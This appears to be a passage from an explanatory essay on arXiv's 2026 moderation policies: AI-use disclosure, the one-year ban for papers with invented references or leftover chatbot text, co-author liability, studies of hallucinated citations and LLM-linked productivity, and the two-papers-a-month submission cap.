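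The better argument against explaining each decision is the time it would take. If arXiv declined a tenth of its September 2026 submissions, it would have about 4,000 decisions to explain. At ten minutes each, moderators would spend about 670 hours a month on explanations, and many of those authors would write back. An author with a chatbot could also fix each stated fault in an afternoon and resubmit a paper that was no better. Hahn later wrote that the underlying problem was that there were more papers than the available experts could handle.

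But a moderator could give a useful reason in less than ten minutes by picking one from a short list, such as "no results", "already known", "outside this category" or "review without proof of acceptance". The software could then add it to the email. Authors would know what to address in an appeal, and some would see that they had no case and not appeal.

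## Bans and submission limits for AI-written papers

arXiv allows authors to write papers with AI, whatever the papers are about. Authors have to report any significant use of a text generator, as they would report other important software, and may not list it as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it. If a chatbot plagiarises a paragraph or invents a reference, the authors can't blame the chatbot.

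arXiv leaves authors to judge what counts as significant. Tidying a few sentences presumably doesn't, and drafting a whole section presumably does. The statement can be short. Avasthi began a blog post criticising arXiv by explaining that she had "ranted to Claude", a chatbot, which organised her complaints into a draft that she then argued with and revised. Authors who disclose nothing run little risk, because detectors can't reliably tell whether an LLM drafted a well-edited paper.

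### The one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv set a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote, according to 404 Media. Dietterich, who then chaired the computer science section, announced the penalty on X. His examples of such evidence were references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to revise a summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. He reasoned that if the authors missed these, nobody can trust the rest of the paper.

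According to the news aggregator Particle.news, a moderator who finds such evidence has to document it, and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban. The author can appeal. arXiv gives no warning for a first offence, and Dietterich called this a "one-strike" rule.

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers it missed. A high score from a detector is not incontrovertible evidence, so somebody still has to find the leftover remark or look up the reference. The Next Web, a technology news site, thought arXiv could enforce the rule without an AI detector because the evidence is in the paper's text.

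References take longer to check than leftover chatbot remarks. A wrong year on a real paper is an ordinary mistake that people often made before chatbots. A title that appears in no database is more suspicious, but it may be a translation or come from an obscure workshop.

Accounts differ on what happens after the year ends. Dietterich said that the author's later papers must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and he gave no end date for this requirement. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that a suspended author can ask for reinstatement. He said arXiv would require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the requirement after three such papers.

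The difference is large for a machine learning researcher. By Dietterich's account, they could never again post a paper before peer review, whereas by Sigurðsson's they might be able to submit normally a year or two after the ban ends. Sigurðsson's account is later and more detailed, so it is probably closer to what arXiv now does.

### Co-authors

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, so someone can lose a year because a colleague pasted in a bad reference. The blogger luispedro objected that this suits some fields better than others. Two or three people may write a paper in under a year and all know it well. Other papers take more than ten years of work and have 20 or 30 authors, several of whom were never active at the same time.

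Someone who collected samples for such a paper may be unable to vouch for its statistics, but they can read the final draft and notice a chatbot's message to the author. Joint liability is therefore fairly reasonable for the evidence Dietterich listed. Joint liability would be much harsher if arXiv began banning people for subtle errors.

The Decoder reported that researchers replying to Dietterich also worried about people being named on papers without their knowledge. Sigurðsson answered that joint responsibility applies only to authors who consented. He called adding a name without consent major misconduct and said arXiv would generally refer such cases to the institutions concerned.

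arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration submitted a bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish that member, though it would also watch the person closely and might suspend them itself. According to Sigurðsson, there have already been several cases of members submitting papers without their collaboration's clearance, or of complete outsiders adding a collaboration's name.

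### What the ban catches

The best estimate of how many invented references reach arXiv comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao, Wang, Ginsparg and colleagues. They extracted 44 million references from arXiv papers posted between January 2020 and August 2025 and searched for each title in two large scholarly databases. They used an LLM to remove items that were not academic references, then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references still failed to match, so they took the failure rate before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the excess.

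By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references, or about one in 250. Most of it was in papers that otherwise looked normal. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. The typical offender therefore seems to have accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking them all up, rather than generated a whole paper and never read it.

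arXiv also gave the researchers 30,981 papers that it had rejected. These had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers, so moderators were already stopping many of the worst cases. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of invented references got through. That was before the ban, and arXiv's moderation was never designed to audit reference lists.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could punish offenders on this scale. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. He argued that authors would have little reason to change if arXiv pursued only a few cases.

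The numbers support his view. If the excess was still 3.6 percent of papers in September 2026, arXiv received about 1,450 papers with invented references that month, or nearly fifty a day, and it has eight section chairs to confirm the bans. Zhao and colleagues' method can't identify offenders, because it estimates how many references are invented without showing which ones. The true number may be higher by now, since a Columbia University audit of biomedical papers, cited by The Next Web, found a fabricated reference in one in 458 papers in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

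But even rare bans can deter people. A researcher who expects to use arXiv for decades would lose a lot if banned, and can look up forty references in an hour or two. A ban matters less to a paper mill, since its customers may need only one or two papers each. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who also studies research integrity, welcomed the rule in the same article as aimed mainly at paper mills, but it will probably work better on careless researchers.

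The rule does nothing about an LLM-written paper with made-up data if its references are real and it contains no leftover remarks from the LLM. It also becomes easier to evade as tools improve, because an author can have one program check another's references before submitting. Sigurðsson said that arXiv has many possible countermeasures. The difficulty is testing and deploying them, since each works only until AI tools and their users adapt.

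Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed biology papers from bioRxiv into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading conferences on language and AI in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference. Requiring peer review will delay a banned author's next paper, but the reviewers may not check its references.

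### Do LLM users write more papers?

arXiv's problem is volume as well as carelessness. Zhao and colleagues studied who was listed last on papers with invented references, which in many fields is the senior author. Before 2023, these authors had published 62 percent fewer papers on arXiv than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had caught up.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the link between LLM use and output more directly in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, another study that Ginsparg co-wrote. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They scored later abstracts by their similarity to the rewrites, and counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper whose abstract scored above a threshold. They compared these authors' monthly output before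 and after that paper with that of similar authors who had no such paper. They excluded the core AI fields, where output was growing fast anyway.

The arXiv part of the study covered 1.2 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Authors' output was 36.2 percent higher after they started using LLMs. The estimated increase was 43 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 23.7 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers are therefore probably honest work by people who used to spend weeks on their English.

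Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet found a flaw in the method. Suppose an author's output never changes and a detector flags papers at random. The month before the author's first flagged paper contains, by definition, no flagged papers, and months without flagged papers tend to be months with few papers of any kind. Later months look productive by comparison. If the detector flags a share p of papers, the logarithm of output appears to rise by

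−ln(1 − p)

even though nothing has happened. At p = 14.7 percent, the rate at which the looser version of the detector flagged papers, the false increase is about 17 percent.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the effect was real but showed that it did not fully explain the link. They ran a random flag at the same rate as their detector, and the detector's estimate was still about 13 percent higher than the random flag's. A stricter version of the detector gave about 20 percent, and a test with a control group chosen to make the estimate too low gave 7 percent. The link therefore remains, but 36 percent is probably too high. They also do not claim that LLMs caused the increase, since someone about to write several papers has more reason to start using a chatbot.

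These figures can't explain arXiv's recent growth. If every author had started using an LLM and become 36 percent more productive, submissions would have risen by 36 percent, but they rose by 96 percent between September 2024 and September 2026. The data end in June 2024, when chatbots mostly helped with the writing, while AI agents can now also write the code and run the analysis. The study also leaves out the fields that matter most here. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.12 million papers up to September 2024, estimated that LLM use was highest in computer science and found more of it among first authors who posted preprints often.

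In Kusumegi and colleagues' original study, papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference followed the same pattern. This finding is more worrying for moderators, who can no longer take an impressively dense abstract as a good sign.

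### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Since 2024, it has also limited them to three active papers at once. Before October, moderators restrained unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris explained that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how many papers one person could write, but AI has made that limit hard to determine.

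闻乐 explains how arXiv applies its two-paper limit. The limit covers all categories combined, so a submitter can't send two papers to cs.AI and two more to cs.LG. A paper counts only toward the limit of the person who uploads it, not those of the co-authors. Rejected papers count because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the submitter deletes before they are announced don't. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises people to plan ahead.

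The cap covers only new submissions, so revised versions of posted papers don't count toward it. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

Suppose a research group has five papers ready in October, just before a conference deadline. If the professor uploads them all herself, as she usually does, she can now submit only two in October, two in November and the last in December. But if she and a postdoc upload two each and a doctoral student uploads one, the group can submit all five that week. Each submitter needs an endorsement for the category, which could be a problem for the student if this is a first submission.

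If moderators reject one of the postdoc's papers, the postdoc can't submit another until November. But if the postdoc spots a serious mistake and deletes the paper before it is announced, they can submit a corrected one. The limit on active papers matters mainly when papers are on hold. If both of the professor's October papers are still on hold in November, she can submit only one more until arXiv deals with one of them.

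An independent researcher with five papers and no co-authors has to wait until December.

### The argument over the cap

arXiv defends the cap mainly with Dietterich's point that a few authors take up too much of the moderators' time. Besides dense AI-written papers, it complained of "thin" papers with little in them and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. 闻乐 recalled how easy such papers are to produce: the researcher Raphael Wimmer had used an AI tool to write up an experiment that he never did, in 54 seconds. A cap does make slicing less attractive, since each slice now uses up a place.

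Avasthi replied that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict them. The cap instead affects a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. A paper mill can avoid the cap by submitting each paper from a different account. Telescoper expected large collaborations to share out their submissions in the same way.

Collaborations can easily get around the submission cap by spreading papers across their members' accounts, which is mostly harmless. Paper mills have more difficulty because every new account needs an endorsement, but they can still use the accounts of customers who have already published on arXiv. The cap works best against one person with a chatbot and a single account, although that person can still submit 24 bad papers a year.

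Avasthi objected more broadly that arXiv is tying the pace of science to how many hours its volunteers can spare. She argued that researchers with AI agents and automated labs can now get from a question to a result in days, and will reach the limit first. She also wants them to post small and unfinished results, including failures, but arXiv increasingly discourages this.

In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, the journalist Cutts (2026) asked whether slower publication might benefit science. She compared it to a penpal app that deliberately delays letters, which made her think harder about what to write. She also pointed out that publishing papers is not the same as making progress. Few people can do careful work as the main author of more than two papers a month. But the cap does not measure care, because a rushed paper counts the same as one that took three years.

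The cap is hardest to justify when a submitter has several good papers ready at once. arXiv could let submitters carry unused submissions over for a few months, so that someone who had posted nothing since summer could submit several papers in October. Paper mills might then save up submissions on idle accounts, but a low maximum would limit how many they could save.

Avasthi would prefer to automate more of the checking. Authors would attach their data, code and a record of how they used AI, and software would test whether the statistics could be reproduced. Papers with good documentation would go through quickly. This would help against invented experiments, and arXiv should probably try it. It would be less useful for a mathematical proof or a conceptual paper on AI safety, which may have no data. It also wouldn't filter out a pointless study if an AI agent had run real code on real data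 and so produced good documentation.

arXiv doesn't present the cap as permanent. Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI, but set no date or test for ending it. *Latest news*, the front page of arXiv's blog, listed no change to the cap by 28 October 2026, and in November arXiv's support site still directed users to the original rules.

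Moderators' rejection rates and waiting times for accepted papers would be better measures of whether the cap had worked than a drop in submissions that autumn. Some of the papers missing in October would only have moved to November, and others would be good papers that their authors posted elsewhere.
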